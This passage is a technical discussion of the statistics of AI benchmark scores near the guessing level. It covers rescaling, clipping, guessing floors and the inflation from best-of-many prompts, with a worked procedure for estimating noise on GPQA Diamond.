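### The noise in a rescaled score

Let q be the expected rescaled score, so that the expected raw score is μ = c + (1 − c)q. For N independent questions, the raw score has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/N. Rescaling stretches the scores by a factor of 1/(1 − c), so it divides the variance by (1 − c)². Since 1 − μ = (1 − c)(1 − q), and μ/(1 − c) = q + c/(1 − c), the variance of the rescaled score is

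(1 − q)(q + c/(1 − c))/N.

An analyst who treats the rescaled score as an ordinary share of right answers would use q(1 − q)/N instead, which underestimates the variance by (1 − q)c/[(1 − c)N]. In the know-or-guess interpretation, this difference is the variance due to lucky guesses on the questions the model doesn't know. With four options, c/(1 − c) is 1/3.

The table compares the two formulas for GPQA Diamond. The standard deviations are in percentage points of the rescaled score.

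| Expected raw score | Expected rescaled score | Simple formula | With guessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0 | 4.1 | – |
| 32.5% | 10% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 2.08 |
| 43.8% | 25% | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.53 |
| 62.5% | 50% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.29 |
| 85% | 80% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.19 |
| 96.3% | 95% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.16 |

The true error hardly changes between chance and the middle of the scale, so a constant error would describe it well there. It peaks at a rescaled score of 33%, which is a raw score of 50%, and falls towards zero near 100%, as in the binomial model. Even near the top, guessing makes the error about 16% larger than the simple formula implies.

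Averaging repeated runs reduces guessing noise more than it reduces most question-sampling noise. A pure guesser's noise comes entirely from sampling answers, so averaging ten runs would cut its standard deviation from 4.1 points to 1.3, provided it guesses independently in each run. A model that always guesses the first option would get the same questions right by luck in every run unless the tester reshuffles the options.

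### What guessing costs in resolution

A rescaled score near chance is noisy, and the capability curve is also flat there. Dividing the standard deviation by the steepness, αq(1 − q), shows that guessing multiplies the capability error by

√(1 + c/((1 − c)q)),

or √(1 + 1/(3q)) for four options. At q = 0.1 the factor is 2.1. With two options it would be 3.3, and with ten options 1.5, so additional plausible options are most useful for testing weak models.

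Another way to express the loss is to ask how many open-ended questions, on which guessing earns nothing, would be as informative as the 198 multiple-choice ones. The number is N × q/(q + c/(1 − c)). The next table uses a slope of 0.2 for illustration, with capability errors in index points:

| Expected rescaled score | Error without guessing | Error with guessing | Equivalent open-ended questions |
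|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 | 10.7 | 11 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 26 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 46 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 140 |
| 95% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 147 |

GPQA Diamond therefore measures a model whose capability is above the benchmark's difficulty more precisely than one equally far below it. It is most precise at a rescaled score of 58% (68% raw), somewhat above the midpoint of the curve. For a model with a rescaled score of 95%, guessing adds only about 0.3 points to the capability error. Near the floor, a single score gives little more than an upper limit on capability.

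### Scores below chance and estimates of σ

About half of pure guessers score below 25%. On 198 questions, 49 right answers give a raw score of 24.7% and a rescaled score of −0.3%, while 50 right answers give a rescaled score of +0.3%. Hugging Face sets the negative score to 0, and Epoch AI raises it to 0.1%.

Clipping, which sets negative rescaled scores to zero, hides much of the noise. Without clipping, the rescaled scores of models that guess every answer at random would average 0, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Clipping raises the average to 1.6 points and cuts the standard deviation to 2.4. As a group, models with no relevant knowledge would then appear to have a little, and their scores would appear less noisy than they are.

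The clip also makes one question matter far too much, for the same reason as at the top of the scale. Suppose we want to know whether a model's expected rescaled score is 1% or 10%. Under a binomial count of the raw answers, 49 right out of 198 favours 1% over 10% by 2.8 log-likelihood units, and one more right answer reduces that support by 0.3. Under a beta distribution for the rescaled score with σ = 0.1, the same extra answer moves the score from the clip at 0.1% to 0.34% and reduces the support for 1% by 2.6 units, eight times as much. This happens even though σ = 0.1 is supposed to represent a test with only 25 effective questions.

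Guessing can distort the estimate of σ as well. The standardised estimator divides each squared residual by 4q(1 − q), which is tiny near chance, while the true variance there is not. If binomial sampling is the only source of noise, the expected value of each standardised square is

(1 + c/((1 − c)q))/(4N).

For GPQA Diamond, this implies an estimated σ of 4.6 percentage points from models with a rescaled score of 50%, 7.4 from models at 10% and 14.9 from models at 2%. The estimate therefore depends on which models are in the data. If seven of ten models have an expected rescaled score of 5% and the other three have 50%, the pooled σ is 8.6 points, or 7.8 after negative scores are clipped. Either value would make the error bars of the three better models much too wide.

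The full beta fit has longer tails than this estimator assumes, so it may behave differently, but its formula for the standard deviation has the same gap at chance. The practical effect depends on the noise scale. With σ = 0.1, the index's error on GPQA Diamond is too small only for raw scores between 25% and about 29%. Above that, it is larger than sampling noise, including the noise from guessing. The range would be wider on a benchmark with a smaller σ or fewer questions.

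Epoch AI's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% excludes most models that only guess, but it doesn't remove near-chance scores from models that qualify. Fewer than 1 guesser in 100 would exceed 10% on a test like GPQA Diamond. The rule for single-subject indices is looser, requiring at least two scores in the subject between 5% and 95%. About one guesser in eight would exceed 5% on a four-option test with 198 questions.

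### A fitted index with guessing floors

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rebuild of the index takes the second approach. It fixes a guessing floor for each benchmark in advance and starts the curve there, so expected scores on a four-option test never fall below 25%. Its beta-distributed noise applies to the raw score, so the noise doesn't fall to zero at that floor. At an expected score of 25%, the noise has a standard deviation of 2σ√(0.25 × 0.75), which is 87% of its maximum.

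The rebuild also replaces the single capability with four skills. Each benchmark's score depends on all four, with a positive weight for each, and a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The lab based each skill's name on the benchmarks that depend on it most: "fluid intelligence" for abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" for GPQA's science subsets, "agentic capabilities" for long computer tasks, and "legacy QA" for older question-answering tests.

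Four skills are hard to estimate from these data because only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found two different sets of skills. The lab therefore added two prior assumptions: human experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and each new release in a model family should, on average, improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same skills, though four placed the human groups differently from the other six.

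On GPQA Diamond, people with doctoral-level training in other fields scored 0.22, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, while experts in the relevant field scored 0.81. If the 0.22 came from 198 single answers, it would be one standard deviation below chance, and about one guesser in six would do as badly. GPQA's developers chose the Diamond questions partly because most non-experts had got them wrong, which probably explains part of the shortfall. On the larger main set, non-experts scored above chance in both biology (0.43) and chemistry (0.31).

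Rescaling turns a score of 0.22 into −4%, which is then clipped to 0.1%. With a slope of 0.2, inverting the curve at 0.1% gives a capability 35 index points below the benchmark's difficulty, a figure that comes entirely from the clip. A curve with a floor handles near-chance scores much better. The score of 0.22 then lies just below the floor, leaving a small residual, and fits any low capability about equally well, so the other scores and the prior assumptions determine how low the estimate goes.

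The floor may also help to explain why the lab's intervals were too wide, with too many observed scores near the middle of their predicted distributions. If σ is 0.1, the predicted standard deviation at chance is 8.7 points, but guessing on 198 questions produces a standard deviation of only 3.1 points. Much of a σ that large probably comes from models' particular strengths, which have no effect when a model is guessing. With the same σ, 39% of the predicted distribution would be below the non-experts' score of 0.22, which would put it close to the middle, although it is fairly low for a guesser.

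So with σ = 0.1, neither index has the right error at chance. In raw percentage points, the rescaled version implies zero, the version with a floor implies 8.7, and the answer for a pure guesser is 3.1. A model with two separate sources of noise would avoid both errors. Its raw variance would be

μ(1 − μ)/N + (ατ_δ(1 − c)q(1 − q))²,

where τ_δ is the standard deviation of models' particular strengths in index points. The first term is sampling noise, which remains at chance. The second comes from particular strengths and disappears there, because the curve is flat. A separate calibration check on scores within a few points of the floor would show whether the lab's intervals are too wide for this reason.

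### When one over the number of options is the wrong floor

A uniform random guesser scores 1/k on average on questions with k options, even if the answer key uses some letters more often than others. Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove this in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* by noting that the guesser picks the right option with probability 1/k, whichever option that is. But language models that don't know an answer rarely guess uniformly.

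A model that doesn't know the answer may still be able to rule out an implausible option. If it can always exclude one of the four, it would average 33% by guessing among the rest, not 25%, and its rescaled score would be 11% even if it knew nothing else. Whether to count this as ability depends on the purpose of the test. Someone measuring scientific knowledge might count eliminating an absurd answer as partial knowledge, but not if the model noticed only that the wrong options were shorter. Testers can check for such clues by showing the model the options without the question.

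Refusals and formatting errors lower the score expected from guessing. If a share r of the answers can't be marked, guessing scores (1 − r)/4 on average. With 20% of answers unusable, this is 20%, which rescales to −7%. The highest possible score also falls to 80%, so adjusting the guessing baseline alone doesn't correct for these failures. It is better to report the share of unusable answers and, if the aim is to measure knowledge, to fix the format and run the test again.

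Letter preferences cause a different error. A model that always answers "C" scores exactly the share of questions whose key is C. If the developers placed the right answers at random, this share has the same 3-point standard deviation as a guesser's score, but the share is the same in every run. With random placement, the most common letter is right on about 29% of the 198 questions on average. If the key were unbalanced and C were right on 40% of the questions, always choosing C would score 40%. Shuffling the options independently for each question brings the expected score back to 25%.

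Some tests need more than one floor. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) considers a vocabulary test in which people say whether a word is real. One of its variants has separate floors for real and invented words. Separate floors make sense because someone who says "yes" whenever they are unsure will do well on the real words and badly on the invented ones. If questions have different numbers of options, the overall floor is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of options for each question. On a test with equal numbers of two-option and five-option questions, the floor is 35%, and the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 5% smaller than the binomial formula gives for that average.

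A more general solution is to measure the floor. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of environments for testing AI on scientific discovery, uses a scale where zero is the result of a trivial policy, such as a random guess or a default recipe, and one is the best result known to be attainable. It fixes both endpoints when it builds each task, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the scores. *BetterBench* (2024), a framework for judging the quality of benchmarks, gives full marks on one of its criteria only to developers who state the random performance level for every task.

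### The best of several guessing runs

Trying several prompts or settings and reporting the highest score also raises the score expected from guessing. Yauney and Mimno propose comparing such a score with the expected best of equally many random guessers. If F(j) is the probability that one guesser gets at most j answers right, the probability that the best of t independent guessers gets at most j right is F(j)ᵗ. These probabilities determine the expected best score, which for GPQA Diamond is about 28% with four guessers, 30% with ten and 34% with 200. After rescaling, these are 4%, 6% and 12%.

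The same formula gives a test of whether a score is significantly better than guessing. A single guesser gets at least 60 of the 198 questions right about 5% of the time. The best of four guessers does so 20% of the time, and the best of ten does so 42% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best score was above the usual chance level, but 56 of those 255 scores (22%) were below the best score expected from as many random guessers as prompts tried. When they reanalysed published results in which testers had tried only ten prompts, the share was 3% to 6%. Correcting for the number of prompts therefore matters most for long searches on small tests with weak models. The correction may be too strict, because it assumes independent guesses, whereas one model's answers under different prompts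 tend to overlap, which lowers the expected maximum.

The index takes each model's highest score across evaluation settings, which creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A model that guessed under four settings would have an expected rescaled score of about 4% instead of 0, and its chance of passing the 5% threshold for a single-subject index would rise from 13% to 42%. Raising the floor to 28% only partly fixes this, because picking the best run also inflates higher scores. Averaging over runs of one fixed setting avoids the bias.

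### Fixing the floor or estimating it

Since 1/k can be wrong, the floor can instead be estimated along with the difficulty and slope. Experience with human tests gives some support for this. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the estimated floor is often below the chance rate, which is why test theorists prefer the name "pseudo-chance level" to "guessing parameter". A well-written wrong answer can attract people who half understand the question, so they do worse than if they had guessed at random.

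For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits a separate floor for every question, using models' answers to two benchmarks in several languages. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares curves with and without a floor in a system that selects questions until the ability estimate is precise enough. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the version with a floor was consistently better. On WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense, the version without a floor had a smaller average error at the strictest precision setting (0.121 against 0.155), but it had the advantage of using 198 questions instead of 70. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* also warns against interpreting the floor as guessing, since it may reflect memorised answers, prompting conventions or a tendency to choose certain options.

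These studies use results on individual questions. An index built from whole benchmark scores has much less information about the floor, because only models scoring close to chance help to determine it, and there may be just a few of them. Four pure guessers would determine the floor to within about 1.5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, but nobody knows in advance which models are guessing. A group of models scoring 29% might be at a floor of 29% or slightly above a floor of 25%, and either explanation can fit the scores, with a different slope for each.

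A wrong floor does most damage to scores close to it. Suppose the true floor is 25% and an analyst uses 28%. With a slope of 0.2 and the difficulty held fixed, the capability estimate changes as follows:

| Raw score | Change in index points |
|---|---|
| 30% | −4.6 |
| 40% | −1.1 |
| 62.5% | −0.4 |
| 90% | −0.2 |

For GPQA Diamond, fixing the floor at 25% is better than estimating it, unless the answers contain many format errors or the tester has measured a different value. Fixing the floor causes negligible error for strong models, and for weak models a badly estimated floor could be just as far off. If there are question-by-question results from many weak models, an analyst can estimate the floor with a prior centred on 25%. The estimate then stays near 25% unless the data are informative enough to move it.

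### Estimating σ with chance included

The following procedure needs only published scores, the number of questions and a fitted capability curve.

1. Choose the floor c: 1/k for questions with k options, or the measured score of a trivial policy if there is one. If an audit has found faulty questions, lower the top of the curve as well.
2. Work with raw scores. If a source gives only rescaled ones, convert them back with c + (1 − c) × rescaled score. A published zero may conceal a negative value, so treat it as "at or below chance" or leave it out of the noise estimate. Where possible, use the average over runs of one setting, not the best run.
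3. Calculate each model's expected raw score, μ = c + (1 − c)q, where q is the height of the logistic curve at the model's capability.
4. Subtract μ from the observed raw score, square the residual and divide it by 4μ(1 − μ).
5. Average the results and take the square root. This is σ, the noise scale on the raw scale. If the same scores also determined the curve, divide the sum by the number of scores minus the number of fitted parameters instead of taking a plain average.

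Here is an invented example for GPQA Diamond with five models, in which other data have already determined the curve:

| Expected rescaled score q | Expected raw score μ | Raw residual | Squared residual | 4μ(1 − μ) | Squared residual divided by 4μ(1 − μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.265 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.78 | 0.0012 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | −0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.88 | 0.0010 |
| 0.40 | 0.550 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.0025 |
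| 0.70 | 0.775 | −0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.70 | 0.0023 |
| 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.0004 |
| Mean | | | 0.0012 | | 0.0015 |

The result is σ = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points, which implies an error of 5.0 points in a rescaled score of 50%. Rescaling the scores first and dividing by 4q(1 − q) would give 8.2 points instead, and the weakest model alone would contribute 61% of the total, because its guesses were right slightly more often than expected.

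6. Compare σ with the binomial value, 1/(2√N). For 198 questions this is 3.6 points, so sampling could explain nearly all the scatter in the example.
7. If σ is clearly larger, estimate the additional noise separately, since it should fade near chance. Subtract μ(1 − μ)/N from each squared residual and add up the differences. Divide the total by the sum of (α(1 − c)q(1 − q))² over all models. The square root is τ_δ, the typical size of models' particular strengths in index points. If the total is negative, set τ_δ to zero. With a slope of 0.2, the example gives 0.7 points, though five scores are far too few for a reliable value.
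8. For the capability error at any score, add the sampling variance μ(1 − μ)/N to (ατ_δ(1 − c)q(1 − q))², take the square root and divide by the steepness of the raw curve, α(1 − c)q(1 − q). In the example the error is 1.2 index points at a rescaled score of 50% and 2.6 at 10%.
9. Repeat the calculation with the floor 3 percentage points higher and lower, refitting the curve each time. If a model's capability estimate moves by more than its error bar, report only an upper limit for that model.
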